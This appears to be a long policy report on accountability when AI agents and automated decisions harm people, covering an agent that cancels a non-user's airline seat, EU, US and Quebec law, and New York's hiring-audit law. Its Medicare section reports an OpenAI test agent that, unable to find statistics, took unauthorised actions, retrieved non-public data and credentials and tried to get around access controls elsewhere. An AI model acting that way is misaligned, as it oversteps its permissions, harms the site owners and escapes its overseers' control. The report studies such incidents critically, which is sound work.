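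Validation failed because the checker relied on the same information and the same misinterpretation as the agent. A much simpler program could have compared the number of passengers on the airline's record with the number Marta had asked about. It would also need to be able to stop the cancellation, since a check that runs afterwards can only record Josef's loss more accurately.

Once the airline has resold the seat, the action can no longer be undone, so Josef needs compensation. Other actions are also hard to undo, to different degrees. A company can restore a file that a coding agent changed, but it can't recall copies that people have already downloaded, and nobody can unsend an email. Shi and DiFranzo conclude that actions that are harder to repair should have stronger checks beforehand.

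When Josef complains, the airline says it received a valid cancellation from the travel agency. The agency says Marta confirmed it, and Marta says she meant only herself. The software company says the agency chose the wording of the confirmation, and the model provider says its documentation recommends asking users before irreversible actions. None of them is lying. Shi and DiFranzo describe several similar divisions of responsibility, such as a model provider that documents safeguards while the deployer gives the agent too much access, or a policy team that requires approval while the approval request appears on screen after payment.

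Josef needs a notice that an agent cancelled his seat, a reference number for that action, the authority the agent relied on, and the name of an organisation that can put things right. He doesn't need the full log, and the travel agency shouldn't show him the rest of the conversation, in which Marta may have explained why she couldn't travel. The reference number needs to work without an account and remain valid long enough for someone who discovers the cancellation at check-in to use it.

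### The Medicare statistics portal

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent got into an Australian government website that publishes statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. The agent was an experimental model in internal training and evaluation, with no outside customer, so OpenAI had made the model, built the system, run it and set its task. The incident is therefore a useful test of whether answers come quickly when one organisation holds every role.

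The timeline below draws on Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which describes emails and texts that the government tabled in parliament, and on Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026). Dates are in Australian time.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent gets into the portal and retrieves public and non-public data |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team documents the incident while reviewing past runs |
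| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, at an inbox for tip-offs from the public |
| 11 September | Staff find the email during a daily check, almost 36 hours after it arrived |
| 15 September | Services Australia confirms the weakness and tells the Australian Signals Directorate, the government's cyber intelligence agency |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator know by now |
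| 22 September | Services Australia first contacts OpenAI for details |

Of the 83 days between the breach and the email, up to 54 passed before OpenAI had documented what its agent had done, and at least 29 passed after that. The first delay was a failure of monitoring. OpenAI explains the second by saying it wanted to finish investigating and then give the agencies a detailed account, but it accepts that it should have shared early findings sooner. The government then took nine days to get the news from a public inbox to the prime minister's office, and twelve to ask OpenAI a question.

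The explanation also changed. The September email said OpenAI had found no evidence that the model accessed patient records, personal information or credentials, such as passwords and access keys. The company's later statement, reproduced at length in Gibson (2026), *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches*, lists credentials among the things the model retrieved, but still says that no individual patient or client records were accessed. The agency had waited 29 days for an account that still needed correcting. First accounts of an incident are often wrong, which is a reason to send one early and correct it later.

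In other respects the later statement is a fairly full answer. The model's task was to find how much the government spends per head on skin medicines in communities in Victoria. When it struggled to find the figures, it took actions nobody had authorised. It was running without all the safeguards of OpenAI's public products. The statement also covers three other Australian bodies whose websites OpenAI's models had used, and describes separately what the models obtained from each. At one of them, the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, the models tried and failed to get around access controls.

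After the matter became public, the Australian prime minister, Anthony Albanese, complained about the delay on 24 September, as Kobie reported in *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’* (2026). Four days later OpenAI apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) and said it had added network restrictions and expanded its monitoring. On 6 October its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, appeared before Australian lawmakers, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI sorry for Australia hack, wants to rebuild trust* (2026).

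On 10 November the Australian government accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review. One recommendation, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), is to "consider" mandatory reporting of AI safety incidents within a set time, which is weaker than the headlines about required reporting. The government also plans an AI safety regulator, according to ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026). It held back the review's findings at first, but the full text is now public as the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*.

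OpenAI explained itself, lawmakers questioned it, and it changed its safeguards. But all this depended on OpenAI finding the incident in its own records and deciding to report it. Even so, a government has far better means of finding out about such an incident than Josef has.

### The guidance from Singapore

In May 2026 Singapore hosted a meeting on AI safety research, which led to a report. A companion report sets out ten principles for managing AI agents. One is auditability, which requires that authorised parties can reconstruct and verify an agent's decisions and actions, both while it runs and afterwards.

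Under the guidance, companies that build agents should log inputs, tool calls, results and the agent's reasoning, including plans it rejected. They should also provide a screen where users can inspect what the agent did for them. Deployers should adapt the logging to their own work, protect the logs from tampering, and set up alerts. If agents from different organisations work together, whoever runs the software that coordinates them has to keep the records consistent.

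That last rule would settle one of the arguments over Josef's seat, because it makes one party responsible for combining the records. The rejected plans could also be useful if they showed that the agent had considered cancelling one seat and decided against it. But an agent's recorded reasoning may not accurately explain why it acted, so the request it sent to the airline is better evidence.

The auditability guidance offers little directly to people who aren't users. It gives users a screen and authorised parties the logs, but Josef is not a user, and the guidance doesn't make him an authorised party. It gives him no notice, no reference number and no one to write to. Shi and DiFranzo would have the organisation use the same record to produce the separate, limited view that someone in his position lacks.

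A related principle, on identity, may help Josef more. Under it, agents should carry proof of who authorised them and for what. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent, for example, signs the requests it sends to websites, so a site can check where they came from. If the travel agency's agent had carried proof that Marta had authorised changes to her own seat only, the airline could have refused to cancel Josef's. Signatures on OpenAI's internal agents might also have let Services Australia trace the June visit from its own logs, if someone had looked. But the proof goes to the airline, so Josef still depends on the airline to tell him who sent the agent.

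### Testing from the outside

An assessor can test a chain of organisations by starting from Josef's position. With the consent of the people affected, she picks 20 actions in which an agent changed something belonging to someone who wasn't its user. Each person contacts whichever organisation they can see, using only what they know, such as a name, a flight and a date. The assessor records how many organisations each person has to approach before one finds the action, how long that takes, and whether that organisation can also repair the damage. An organisation that says it isn't responsible passes only if it names the one that is and forwards the complaint.

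She should ask each organisation the same question separately, such as "Who decided that this agent could cancel seats for other passengers?" If the travel agency names the software company and the software company names the travel agency, either nobody made that decision or nobody will take responsibility for it.

The Medicare incident suggests also testing how an organisation handles the notices it receives. Services Australia's security centre was staffed around the clock, but OpenAI's email went to an inbox that staff checked once a day. With a senior manager's agreement, the assessor can send a harmless notice about an agent's action to each address the organisation publishes, sending one of the notices late on a Friday, and time how long each takes to reach someone who can investigate.

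## What do current laws require?

Josef would be more likely to get an answer if he could cite a law requiring someone to give him one. Which laws help him depends on where he lives, whether the organisation is public or private, and whether the law has started to apply. Many AI-specific duties do not apply yet, so people who want an answer today mostly rely on older rules about personal data. The table lists the main rules as of early December 2026.

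| Rules | Who must follow them | Dates |
|---|---|---|
| General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), EU | Public and private organisations that use personal data | Since May 2018 |
| AI Act, EU | Providers and deployers of AI systems | In stages, with most duties for high-risk systems starting in December 2027 or August 2028 |
| Product Liability Directive, EU | Makers of products, including software | National laws due by 9 December 2026 |
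| Privacy laws, Quebec | Public bodies and businesses | Rules on automated decisions since September 2023 |
| Memorandum M-25-21, United States | Federal agencies | April 2025, with a year to adopt the practices for high-impact AI |
| SB 26-189, Colorado | Developers and deployers of software that materially influences important decisions | From 1 January 2027 |
| Privacy regulations on automated decisions, California | Larger businesses, but not public agencies | From 1 January 2027 |

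Suppose Ruth lives in the EU, where her agency has to follow the GDPR and, eventually, the AI Act.

### When the AI Act's duties start

Most of the AI Act's duties concern high-risk systems. Annex III lists sensitive uses, such as hiring and credit scoring. Annex I covers AI in products that EU safety law already regulates, such as medical devices. Ruth's score would come under Annex III, which includes systems that public authorities use to grant, reduce or withdraw benefits.

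The duties for Annex III systems were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them a few days before that date. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) explains that both the technical standards and the national authorities that would enforce the rules were late.

Under the new dates in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 113*, Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, which define high-risk systems and contain most of the duties, apply from 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems. Provisions without their own date have applied since 2 August 2026.

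| Article | Duty | Who owes it | To whom | Date in Article 113 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 and 19 | Build in automatic logs and keep those under its control | Provider | Authorities can request access | December 2027 or August 2028 |
| 26(6) | Keep the logs under its control | Deployer | No individual | December 2027 or August 2028 |
| 26(11) | Tell people that a high-risk system is in use | Deployer | People the decision concerns | December 2027 |
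| 72 | Monitor the system after sale | Provider | No individual | August 2026 |
| 73 | Report serious incidents | Provider | National authority | August 2026 |
| 85 | Take complaints into account | National authority, or the EU's AI Office for some systems | Any person or organisation | August 2026 |
| 86 | Explain a decision | Deployer | The affected person | August 2026 |

Articles 72, 73, 85 and 86 apply from the earlier date because they are in Chapter IX, which the EU did not postpone. On paper, Ruth already has a right to an explanation under Article 86. But that article covers only decisions based on high-risk systems listed in Annex III, and Article 6, which classifies those systems as high-risk, does not apply until December 2027.

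*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) concludes that the right's practical reach follows the later timetable. Law firms describe the postponement more narrowly. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* says it covers only Chapter III and leaves other obligations relevant to high-risk systems in place, though the example it gives is the transparency rules. Another law firm's briefing, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), likewise treats August 2026 as the start date for everything the EU did not postpone.

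Ruth's lawyer could argue that Annex III already lists benefits decisions. The agency could reasonably reply that the list alone doesn't settle which systems are high-risk, because Article 6 exempts listed systems that pose no significant risk. The later date is probably safer to plan for, unless a court decides otherwise. The same problem affects Articles 72 and 73, which also concern high-risk systems. Article 85 is different because it covers any breach of the Act, including breaches of rules that already apply.

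Systems already in use may have even longer. Under Article 111(2), the Act generally applies to a high-risk system already on the market when the new rules start only if its design later changes significantly. A private company could therefore keep an unchanged system outside the high-risk rules indefinitely. Systems intended for public authorities have a final deadline, which FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) places in August 2030, so Ruth's agency may have until then to comply if it keeps its present score.

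The European Parliament and Council explain in the amending regulation that one lawful sale before the deadline also exempts units of the same type and model sold later, as long as the design stays the same. Their explanation doesn't settle whether retraining a model on new data is a significant change to its design. For a provider that retrained twice in fourteen months, as Ruth's did, that question could matter more than any of the dates.

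### Notice

The GDPR requires organisations to tell people about fully automated decisions with serious effects and to give them meaningful information about the logic and likely consequences. Organisations usually have to do this when they collect the data, or within a month if they got it from somewhere else. A claimant might therefore get this notice in a long privacy statement years before any decision about her.

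Article 26(11) of the AI Act requires deployers to tell people when an Annex III system makes or helps make decisions about them, according to the text in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 26*. The notice doesn't have to give reasons or explain how to challenge a decision. Employers must also tell workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work.

Since 2 August 2026, chatbots have had to tell users that they are dealing with AI, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). That duty falls on the provider, so the company that supplies the agency's website assistant must design it to tell Ruth that it is a machine. But the agency has no duty yet under Article 26(11) to tell her that a machine scored her claim.

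Quebec's rule is closer to what she needs. Since 22 September 2023, a public body or business that makes a decision exclusively by automated processing of personal information must tell the person so when or before it informs them of the decision.

In the United States, the rules for federal agencies have become weaker on this point. Under a 2024 memorandum, agencies had to notify people when AI led to an adverse decision about them. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees how agencies operate, replaced that memorandum with M-25-21, which does not include this notice in its list of minimum practices.

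Some states are moving in the other direction. From January 2027, California businesses must give notice before they use automated technology for significant decisions about jobs, housing, credit, education or healthcare. Colorado's rules start on the same day. The state passed a broader AI law in 2024, postponed it, and replaced it in May 2026 before it took effect. The replacement drops the earlier law's general duty of care against discrimination but requires notice that automated technology is in use and a further notice within 30 days if the decision goes against the person.

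### Records

The EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 12 Record-Keeping* lists three purposes for these records: identifying risks and substantial modifications, supporting the provider's monitoring, and letting deployers monitor how the system operates. The list does not include explaining a decision to the person it affected. The Act specifies what the records must contain only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in public places, where they must identify the people who verified each match.

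Providers and deployers must each keep the logs under their control for a period appropriate to the system's purpose, and for at least six months. Ruth's hearing took place fourteen months after the suspension. An agency that deleted its logs after six months might argue that it had followed the rule. A tribunal could reasonably answer that a period too short for an appeal isn't appropriate for a system that stops benefits.

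Under the amended text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), providers must keep technical documentation available to the authorities for ten years after putting a system on the market. Authorities can also request access to a provider's logs. Neither provision gives Ruth a right to see the documentation or the logs.

Under the GDPR, she can ask the agency for a free copy of the personal data it holds about her, and it normally has one month to reply. The copy should include the score and the job record, so she could find the mistake long before the hearing. The right covers only data about her, so it doesn't extend to an official's reasons for choosing 80.

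The GDPR also forbids organisations from keeping personal data for longer than they need it. This gives them a reason to set a deletion date, but they can legitimately set a later one if someone may still appeal. In California, civil rights regulations have required employers since October 2025 to keep data from automated decision systems for at least four years.

### Monitoring

Article 72 requires providers to collect and review information about how their systems perform in use, so that they can correct problems. Providers will have a lot of freedom in how they do this, because the amending regulation removed the European Commission's power to impose a standard monitoring plan. The Commission must instead publish guidance with a voluntary template by 2 September 2027.

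Deployers must monitor the system too, following the provider's instructions for use. If they have reason to think that using it as instructed may create a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, they must tell the provider and the authority without undue delay and stop using it. A provider that has reason to think its system breaks the Act must fix, withdraw, disable or recall it. The provider must also inform deployers, but it doesn't have to inform the people the system has already affected.

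Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires providers to report a serious incident to the authority in the country where it happened, immediately where possible and no later than 15 days after learning of it, as Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 30* explains. The limit is ten days for a death and two days for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The authority then has seven days to take appropriate measures, according to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 73*.

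A breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights counts as a serious incident even if nobody is injured, and data protection is a fundamental right in the EU. Two hundred false job records would arguably qualify, since the GDPR requires personal data to be accurate. It is less clear that Ruth's record alone would. The Commission published draft guidance in September 2025, but FPF's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* reports that the final version was still unpublished in summer 2026.

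OpenAI took at least 29 days to tell the Australian government about its agent's visit to the Medicare portal, which would have been too long under Article 73 of the AI Act. But OpenAI had not released the agent, and the Act excludes testing before a system goes on the market, unless the testing takes place in real-world conditions. Even without that exclusion, an agent looking for spending statistics would not obviously have been a high-risk system.

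Article 4a, added by a July 2026 amendment, makes it easier to look for harm to small groups. It allows deployers to use sensitive data, such as ethnicity or health, to detect and correct bias, but only if other data, including artificial data, would not work. Deployers must restrict access to the sensitive data and delete it once they have corrected the bias. FPF notes that the article applied as soon as the amendment entered into force. An agency that wants to check its suspensions by ethnicity therefore has a clearer legal basis, though the article does not require it to check.

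M-25-21 requires US federal agencies to test high-impact AI before use, assess its impact, and monitor it for poor performance and harm. A use is high-impact if the system's output is a principal basis for decisions with a significant effect on people's rights or safety. Agencies reported 3,611 uses of AI in their 2025 inventory and classed 445 of them as high-impact (Caputo, 2026, *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*). They had until April 2026 to document the required practices. An agency must stop a high-impact use that doesn't comply, but its chief AI officer can waive individual practices.

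The memorandum doesn't bind the states, which run many US benefit programmes. Idaho's budget tool for people with disabilities would be outside it.

### Explanation

Article 15 of the GDPR gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions about them. Article 22 defines these as decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. For years, a company that only calculated scores could say that it made no decisions, and the company that received the scores could say that it didn't know how they were calculated.

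The EU's Court of Justice closed much of that gap in December 2023, in the SCHUFA case (C-634/21). A bank had refused someone a loan after receiving a score from SCHUFA, a large German credit agency. When the applicant asked about the score, SCHUFA described in general terms how its scoring worked but withheld the factors and weights as trade secrets. It also argued that its customers made the decisions.

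The court ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the recipient "draws strongly" on it to decide about a contract. It reasoned that otherwise nobody would owe the applicant a useful answer, because the bank generally lacked the information and the credit agency would have no duty to supply it.

The ruling may let Ruth argue that the provider owes her an explanation too, if it calculates scores for its own purposes, as SCHUFA did, and the agency relies on them heavily. If the provider only processes data on the agency's instructions, the duty stays with the agency. The ruling also makes it harder for the agency to avoid Article 22 by having a caseworker click "confirm" after seeing the score of 86.

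The EU Court of Justice ruled on what an explanation of an automated decision must contain in Dun & Bradstreet Austria (C-203/22), decided in February 2025. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated credit check rated her a poor risk. The court held that she was entitled to learn, in terms she could understand, which of her personal data the credit company had used and how. Telling her how far different personal data would have changed the result might be enough, but a complex formula or a detailed description of every step would not.

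For Ruth, that could mean learning that she would have scored 35 without the job. It might also mean hearing about a £20 difference in rent, which would not reveal the false record, so she should ask for the underlying data as well.

Trade secrets can limit this right, but national law can't automatically deny access whenever one is involved. A company that wants to withhold information as a trade secret must give it to the data protection authority or the court, which then decides how much the person can see.

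The European Commission proposed changes to Article 22 of the GDPR in November 2025. One would let a company treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it. White & Case report that the GDPR amendments were still under negotiation after the AI Act changes took effect in July 2026, so both rulings still stood then.

Article 86 of the AI Act adds to the GDPR right mainly by also covering decisions in which a human takes part (AI Act Service Desk, *Article 86*).

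| | GDPR | AI Act, Article 86 |
|---|---|---|
| Type of decision | Solely automated, including a score that others rely on heavily | Based on a system's output, even if a person decides |
| Systems | Any that use personal data | High-risk systems in Annex III, except critical infrastructure |
| Who explains | The organisation that controls the data | The deployer |
| Content | The logic, significance and likely consequences | The system's role and the main elements of the decision |
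| Deadline | Normally one month | None stated |

The right to an explanation in Article 86 of the EU AI Act applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the same right. It excludes AI that is high-risk only because it is part of a regulated product, so a patient can't use it to ask about software that is high-risk only because it is a medical device.

Its wording might still help settle whether the agency must explain why it suspends claims above 80, which the GDPR rulings leave open. That reason concerns the agency's rule, not Ruth's data, but it could count as one of the "main elements of the decision". *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (2026) uses credit scoring to argue that "explanation" should be interpreted broadly, because the methods software uses to generate explanations are inadequate.

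Quebec's law specifies in more detail what must be disclosed. Companies and public bodies must tell the person, on request, which personal information they used, the reasons for the decision, and the principal factors and parameters that led to it. This applies only if the decision was exclusively automated.

US law has long required decision-makers in some fields to give reasons for their decisions. A lender that refuses credit must give the applicant the specific main reasons, or explain how to get them, normally within 30 days of receiving a completed application. From January 2027, people in California will be able to ask a business how its technology reached a significant decision about them, and deployers in Colorado will have to describe the technology's role in an adverse decision even if the person doesn't ask.

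### Review

The AI Act gives Ruth no right to have the decision about her reconsidered. It requires deployers to have competent people with enough authority oversee the system, but those people don't have to hear her case. Before first using a high-risk system, public bodies must also assess its effects on fundamental rights and describe their arrangements for complaints. They must send the results to the national authority.

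The GDPR goes further for fully automated decisions. If the decision rests on a contract or on consent, the person can insist on human intervention, give her side, and contest the result. Benefits decisions usually rest on legislation instead, which must then contain suitable safeguards. Ruth would have to look in that legislation, and in her country's ordinary law on appeals, to find out how to take her case to the tribunal.

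Quebec law requires that a person have the opportunity to submit observations to a staff member who is in a position to review the decision. The caseworker on Ruth's first call would not meet this requirement, because they could see the score but couldn't change anything.

Under M-25-21, agencies should give people affected by high-impact AI a timely human review and a chance to appeal, where appropriate, but it is a White House instruction, not a statute that people can sue under. The US Constitution may offer more protection to someone in Ruth's position. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the Supreme Court held that a state must offer a hearing before it ends welfare payments that people need to live on. But six years later, the court did not require a full hearing before the government stopped disability benefits.

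Colorado's new law will let people request a human review of an adverse decision, to the extent that this is commercially reasonable. California will let people opt out of automated decisions, but a business can generally refuse if it offers an appeal to a person with the authority to overturn the result.

California's definition of an automated decision excludes decisions in which a person knows how to interpret the system's output, considers it together with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. A business that relies on this exception should be able to show assessors that it meets all three conditions.

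### Remedy

Under the GDPR, Ruth can require the agency to correct the false job record without undue delay. In the United States, if the company that supplied the record counts as a consumer reporting agency, she could dispute the record with that company, which would normally have 30 days to investigate. Correcting the record removes the agency's reason for withholding her payment but doesn't by itself restore it.

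A person affected by an AI system can also complain to a regulator. Under the GDPR, the data protection authority has to handle the complaint and tell her the outcome, and she can go to court if it doesn't. The AI Act gives her a weaker right. According to the text in Springlex's *Article 85 Right to lodge a complaint with a market surveillance authority*, anyone with grounds to suspect a breach can complain, and the authority must take the complaint into account in its surveillance work. The article doesn't entitle her to a decision on her own case.

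Ruth would complain to her national authority. PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems* reports that the EU's AI Office handles complaints about a narrower group of systems, mainly those in very large online platforms or search engines and those whose provider also made the underlying general-purpose model. The European Commission's *AI Act complaints tool* requires complainants to identify themselves, gives them a reference number and, if they consent, can pass a misdirected complaint to a national authority.

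Compensation depends on what kind of harm the person suffered. The EU's new Product Liability Directive makes manufacturers pay for damage from defective products even if nobody proves they were at fault. It treats software, including AI, as a product. It covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and the loss of personal files. EU countries must put it into national law by 9 December 2026, and it applies to products put on the market after that date.

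Its rules on evidence address the problem the families in the Tesla case had. An injured person must present enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible. The court must then order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence it holds, as far as is necessary and proportionate, while protecting trade secrets. If the manufacturer doesn't comply, the court presumes that the product was defective. If a car sold under the new rules were in a similar crash in the EU, and the company withheld a collision snapshot despite such an order, it would have to defend itself against the presumption that the car was defective.

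The court also presumes a defect if the product did not meet mandatory safety rules meant to prevent the kind of damage that occurred, or if it obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use. If technical complexity makes the case excessively difficult to prove, the injured person may need to show only that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely. The manufacturer can try to disprove any of these presumptions.

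None of this helps people whose only loss is income, or people who face discrimination. The European Commission proposed a separate AI liability law with similar evidence rules for fault-based claims, but withdrew it in 2025.

Only the attorney general can enforce Colorado's new law, while California's privacy agency and attorney general enforce that state's rules on automated decisions. A person who wants compensation in either state has to sue under another law, as Derek Mobley did when he sued Workday under discrimination law.

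Ruth would probably claim under the GDPR, which allows compensation for both financial loss and distress. She would have to prove that the agency broke the rules, for example by using inaccurate data, and that this caused her damage. The Court of Justice has ruled that a breach alone is not enough, but that the damage need not reach any minimum level of seriousness. Ruth could easily prove she was charged a late fee by her landlord, but it would be harder to prove the distress she suffered while worrying about eviction for weeks.

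## Can a system comply with the law and still fail to answer?

Yes, and the EU's AI Act partly provides for this. Article 82 covers high-risk systems that comply with the Act but still present a risk to people's health, safety or fundamental rights. A national authority that finds such a system must require the company or agency responsible to remove the risk. In Osborne Clarke's copy of the text, the authority first consults the public body that protects the rights concerned, and the European Commission later decides whether the measure was justified.

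Suppose the high-risk rules apply in full and Ruth's agency follows all of them. It keeps its logs for six months, a trained official oversees the score, and its letters mention AI. The employment feed still attributes other people's jobs to some claimants. The authority could use Article 82 to make the agency stop accepting weak matches. But the article doesn't require anyone to tell Ruth what happened, explain her score or pay her for the missed months.

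Article 83 lists formal faults that an authority must act on, such as missing CE marks, EU database entries or technical documentation. An inspector can check for all of these without speaking to anyone the system has affected.

An organisation can comply with the law without giving the people its AI system affects an answer they can use. Evidence of compliance, such as a policy, a log or a dated letter, is mostly about what the organisation did, so showing that someone got an answer also takes evidence about that person. For example, an agency may be able to prove that it sent a woman an explanation within a month, even though she can't tell from it that her file contains someone else's job. An organisation can also break the law and still answer people well. A small charity might forget to register its system, which is a breach, yet phone back everyone who complains and correct mistakes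 the same week.

### New York's hiring law

New York City's Local Law 144 shows that even compliance can be hard to establish. Employers that use certain automated tools to choose whom to hire or promote must get an independent bias audit every year, publish a summary, and tell candidates about the tool. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) has enforced the law since July 2023.

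The audit reports impact ratios, each of which is the share of a group that the tool selects, divided by the same share for the most-selected group. If a tool selects 40 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women, the ratio for women is 30/40 = 0.75. Under a rule of thumb in US discrimination law, a ratio below 0.8 deserves a closer look. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.5 and comply, though it may have trouble under other laws.

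If Daniel, the rejected candidate, had applied for a job in New York, an employer that fully complied with the law would have told him that software would assess him and which qualifications it would consider. He could also have looked up how the tool treated men and women in general. But he still wouldn't know why it marked him down, and the law wouldn't entitle him to have the decision reviewed.

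For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 Cornell University students searched for the audits and notices of 391 employers in October and November 2023. They acted as job seekers and spent up to 30 minutes on each employer's website and its LinkedIn and Indeed pages. The researchers then checked the students' findings and invited employers to correct mistakes.

| Employers | Number | Published an audit | Published a notice |
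|---|---|---|---|
| With a job open in New York | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| Without one | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| Total | 391 | 18 | 13 |

The study can't show whether the about 95 per cent of employers with no published audit broke the law. They may not use such a tool, may not have heard of the law, or may have decided that their tool falls outside it. The researchers call this situation, in which outsiders can count the employers that comply but can't tell how many don't, "null compliance".

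Much of the uncertainty comes from the rule on which tools count. A tool is covered if the employer relies on its score alone, gives the score more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Suppose two employers rent identical software. One gives the score 40 per cent of the weight, the interview 35 and the CV 25, so it needs an audit. The other gives the interview 40 per cent and the score 35, so it doesn't need one. Each employer decides for itself whether its tool is covered, and the law gives candidates no way to challenge that decision. Of the 26 employers that replied to the researchers, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

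The published audits showed little sign of bias, with only nine of 386 impact ratios below 0.8. The tools may have been that fair, or employers may have withheld worse results. Auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools on the market fall below 0.8, and some had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. One employer had taken down a report with two areas below 0.8 before the students began. Employers also left out a fifth of the ratios, as city rules allow when a group makes up less than 2 per cent of the data. The audits can therefore miss harm to those groups.

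The study covers only the law's first months and employers that tend to hire Cornell graduates, and it would have missed notices sent after someone applies. Even so, trained students clicked through an average of 17 pages looking for a notice and 19 looking for an audit, often without success, and an ordinary applicant is unlikely to do better.

The audits also vary in what they test. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the city's rules let the auditor decide how to access the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

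In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, whose office audits public bodies, reported on how the city had enforced the law from July 2023 to June 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises the results. The department had reviewed 32 published audits and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same 32.

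The auditors also called 311, the city's general helpline, with questions about hiring tools, and 75 per cent of their test calls never reached the department. Washington Legal Foundation's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026) adds that the department had received very few complaints and hadn't checked whether its complaint intake was working. So the low number of complaints is weak evidence that employers were behaving well.

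The department accepted most of the Comptroller's recommendations. It has since gained more staff, a research division and a new commissioner, Sam Levine. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) tells companies to expect tougher enforcement, including on algorithmic decisions. That should produce more audits and notices, but Daniel would still have no right under this law to learn why he was rejected.

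### How procedures come to count as compliance

The sociologist Lauren Edelman studied how US employers responded to the civil rights laws of the 1960s. Those laws banned discrimination but barely specified what an employer had to do to comply. Personnel managers and lawyers introduced measures that outsiders could see, such as written policies, equal opportunity offices and complaint procedures, and other employers copied them. Judges then began to treat these measures as evidence that an employer had behaved fairly, often without asking whether they worked.

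Edelman called this process legal endogeneity. "Endogenous" means coming from within, and she argued that the law's meaning came partly from the organisations it was supposed to control. In *When Organizations Rule* (2011), she and her colleagues examined 1,024 US federal court opinions on employment discrimination from 1965 to 1999 and found that judges increasingly deferred to employers' procedures.

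Two Supreme Court rulings from 1998 show why a judge might do so. In some harassment cases, an employer can defend itself by showing that it took reasonable care and that the employee unreasonably failed to use its complaint procedure. That is fair if the procedure works. If everyone in the office knows that complaints achieve nothing, an employee has a good reason not to complain, but she then has to convince a court that complaining would have been useless.

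AI law leaves similar gaps. The EU's technical standards are late, and key phrases such as New York's "substantially assist" are open to interpretation. Compliance staff, vendors and law firms will therefore determine much of what these laws mean in practice. Certificates can add to the confusion, because an organisation can get certified under ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI, by showing that it has suitable processes, without showing how any particular product affects people.

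From October 2027, a new Connecticut law will require employers to tell people about automated tools that substantially influence decisions about them. Using such a tool will be no defence against a discrimination claim, but courts may consider whether the employer tested it for bias, according to the Washington Legal Foundation. Employers will have a reason to test properly if judges ask what the tests found and what the employer did about it, but a reason to buy the cheapest test available if judges only note that testing took place. An earlier version of the bill would also have made employers state the core reasons for an adverse decision, but the legislature dropped that requirement.

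Courts can resist the tendency Edelman described, as the Amsterdam Court of Appeal did in the Uber case. Some procedures do improve the decisions people receive. Abiri says this is true of Meta's Oversight Board, a court-like body that reviews the company's content decisions, but doubts that good procedure can explain why a private company should hold so much power over public debate.

### Where compliance work helps

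A legal duty can also lead to something staff find useful. In *Engaged AI Governance*, Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos (2026) followed a start-up with about ten people in development and related roles. Its industrial training software isn't high-risk under the AI Act, but the company's leaders wanted to prepare for the Act anyway. In November 2025, eight of its staff spent 90 minutes discussing 14 requirements from the Act.

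Logging was the clear success. The developers already wanted a better way to investigate errors that customers reported, so they installed one tool for compliance and for this. One engineer said the company used to rely on customers' often incomplete descriptions, but "now we can trace exactly what happened." If Ruth's agency could do the same, her first phone call might have been enough.

Staff cared much less about technical documentation and formal risk management. They put both in the "Money Pit" corner of their chart, for high effort and little benefit, and said the documentation's value beyond compliance was "negligible". The researchers think this was because staff valued duties they expected to help users or developers, but saw those they expected to help auditors as box-ticking.

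People like Ruth, who are neither users nor auditors, have no obvious place on that chart. They may depend most on the paperwork that developers resent, since a tribunal would check it for any sign that somebody had considered claimants with the same name. It might help to show developers one real complaint that nobody could answer because the documentation was missing.

The study had only eight participants, and Jarvers was also the start-up's AI governance officer, so participants were giving opinions about a colleague's job. The study shows that a logging duty can improve fault-finding, but not how often it does. Seven participants also agreed that governance competes with product quality for time.

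Checklists can save some of that time. Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026), in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, worked with the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo to turn the Act's technical requirements into questions for developers of hiring software. Their hardest case is a company that builds its product on someone else's language model. The company is responsible for compliance but may be unable to get the information to prove it. A checklist at least reveals that problem before a rejected candidate asks a question that nobody can answer. The checklist has not yet been evaluated empirically, and Punzi and colleagues call technical compliance "only a first level of conformity".

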